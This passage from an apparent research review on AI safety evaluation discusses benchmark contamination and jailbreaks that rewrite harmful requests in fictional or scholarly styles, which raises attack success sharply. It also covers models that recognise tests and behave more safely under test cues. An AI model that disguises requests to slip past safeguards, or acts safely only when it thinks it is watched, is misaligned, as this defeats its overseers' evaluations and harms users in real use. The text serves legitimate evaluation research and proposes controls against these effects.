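A model can also improve its score by learning how benchmark requests are usually worded. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on openly criminal phrases that real attackers would be unlikely to use. Many items are also close copies of each other. At one similarity threshold, only about 11% of AdvBench's items had no near-duplicate, compared with almost 94% in an equally large sample from GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, about 16% at the same threshold.

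Golchin and Wetter then had a language model rewrite the requests without the telltale phrases while keeping their intent and details. The average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench.

They conclude that the datasets mostly measure reactions to overt wording. The size of the increase suggests that responses do depend on wording, but some of the rewrites also moved the request from the real world to a fictional one. A model might reasonably respond differently to a question about an invented world, so the results combine the effects of wording and context. However, their judge model checked that each successful answer was practical as well as unsafe, so harmless fiction is less likely to explain the whole increase.

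Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (AHB), which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included in their analysis. Across 31 models, 3.8% of the original harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 55% of versions rewritten in literary or scholarly styles. The success rate for rewritten requests ranged from 36.8% to 64.7%, depending on the style.

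Large differences between developers also appeared only when the requests were rewritten. The rate rose by 14 points to 16.7% for Anthropic's models and by 72.5 points for Moonshot AI's. But the rewrites disguise the request and add a complicated interpretation task, so they test resistance to jailbreaks as well as dependence on familiar words.

To isolate the effect of stock wording, the evaluator should use milder changes. People could rewrite each request as an ordinary user might phrase it, without disguising the aim, and do the same for the harmless items. If the new model's advantage disappears on the rewritten items, it probably depended on the original wording.

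Near-duplicates need to be grouped before the analysis. Ten versions of the same request provide much less evidence than ten unrelated requests, so a bootstrap should resample groups rather than individual items. The developer should also keep each group entirely in either the training data or the test, because otherwise the model will have been trained on something almost identical to a test item.

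### Models that recognise a test

A new model might behave better only when a prompt looks like a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to tell test conversations from real ones. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best model scored 71%, while people scored 82%.

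Much of this ability seems to depend on format. The researchers also used prompts that paired benchmark-style or casual wording with either a test or a real-use purpose. On these, the best score was 62%, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 68% to 51%. In a task shift, the new format may make a prompt look less like a test, so a fall in safety could come from the loss of that cue rather than from the new task.

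To see whether such cues affect behaviour, Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models HarmBench's 200 plain requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the unchanged requests. The rate fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. The drop was therefore not specific to being told about a test. Either statement may have made the models take the request more seriously.

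Individual results varied widely around the averages. For example, describing the situation as hypothetical raised Qwen2 7B's compliance by 30 points. The results also depended on the scoring method, with 21 of the 140 comparisons significant under a judge model but only one under a keyword search.

Nayan and colleagues also sent 120 harmless prompts without changing their wording, and the results varied by 0.14 percentage points on average. This shows that the test software added little noise, but not that the introductions affected only harmful requests. Testing that would require adding the same introductions to harmless requests.

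Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested isn't enough to tell whether it recognizes a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a signal in the activations of each of six open models that separated test prompts from real conversations. Yet when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test.

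The internal signal also correlated only weakly with what the models wrote. The correlation stayed below 0.19 across all models and layers, and for four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction in the activations. A model's not mentioning a test is therefore weak evidence that it has not recognised one. The internal signal is not a dependable substitute either, because it may partly reflect differences in format.

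A more practical control is to run both models on harmful and harmless items with a cue that suggests a test, with a cue that suggests real use, and with no cue. If the new model is safer than the old one only with the test cue, the gain may not carry over to real use. More realistic items also help. In early versions of *SayDo*, models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks before the hazard.

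### Whether training on more tasks helps

Wang, Teng and colleagues tested in a second experiment whether multiple-choice training could close the gap they had found. They turned Do-Not-Answer's questions into pairs of safe and unsafe replies and trained five models to choose between them. They then evaluated the models on the *Fake Alignment* test, whose questions did not overlap with the training set. Nearly all the models passed about 80% or more of the questions in both formats, and ChatGLM2 raised that share by 69 points.

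Training on multiple choice thus helped far more with new multiple-choice questions than memorising the open answers had. This suggests that developers should train models on the formats they will use. It provides little evidence about whether the gain carries over to other formats, because the models had already passed at least 85% of the open questions. It is also unclear whether the models learned to recognise harm or only to prefer the style of a refusal, since the safe replies in both sets came from the same process.

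Strengthening refusals may not be enough to make agents safe. Gupta and colleagues found that the internal signal behind chat refusals weakened in four of five models when they had to choose an action. Artificially restoring the signal stopped only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four of the models. Where it did stop an unsafe call, the model mostly made no call instead of a safe one.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behaviour may be inherently harder to carry over than the ability to do a task. They describe the difficulty with the Lipschitz constant:

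$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{\theta_1\ne\theta_2}\frac{\lVert f(\theta_1)-f(\theta_2)\rVert}{\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert}$$

Here *f* gives the best behaviour for each task *θ*. The constant is the largest ratio of the change in behaviour to the change in the task. If it is large, two similar tasks may require very different behaviour, so practice on one helps less with the other.

For a simple mathematical control system, Slutzky and colleagues prove that adding a safety requirement multiplies the constant by at least a certain factor. That factor can be arbitrarily large, but in some cases it is below 1, and in those cases the theorem does not show that safety is harder. In their simulations, however, the constant was consistently larger with the safety requirement.

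They also tested the idea on a language model, training Llama 3.2 1B to imitate GPT-5.2 as it handled customer records in a simulated web browser. In one version, GPT-5.2 followed safety rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and in the other it ignored them. The table shows how far Llama's behaviour differed from GPT-5.2's.

| Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
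|---|---|---|
| With safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Without safety rules | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The model imitated both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new ones its error rose by 9.5 with the safe teacher and by only 1.2 with the other. An evaluator who checked only whether the model could complete new tasks might miss a loss of safety. But the error measures distance from the teacher, not how often the model did something unsafe, and a one-billion-parameter model may learn less from each example than a larger one. The experiment also covers only imitation, and a model that practises in the environment and learns from the results might carry over more of what it learns to new tasks.

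In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents (2026)*, researchers trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness, using a benchmark of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. They expected the helpfulness training to undo most of the safety gain, as it had in earlier research on chat, but 84% of the gain remained. The requests were legitimate but carried risks, so the result concerns how carefully agents work, not whether they refuse. It shows that a safety gain can survive further training on the same kind of task, but doesn't show whether the gain would carry over to a new kind.
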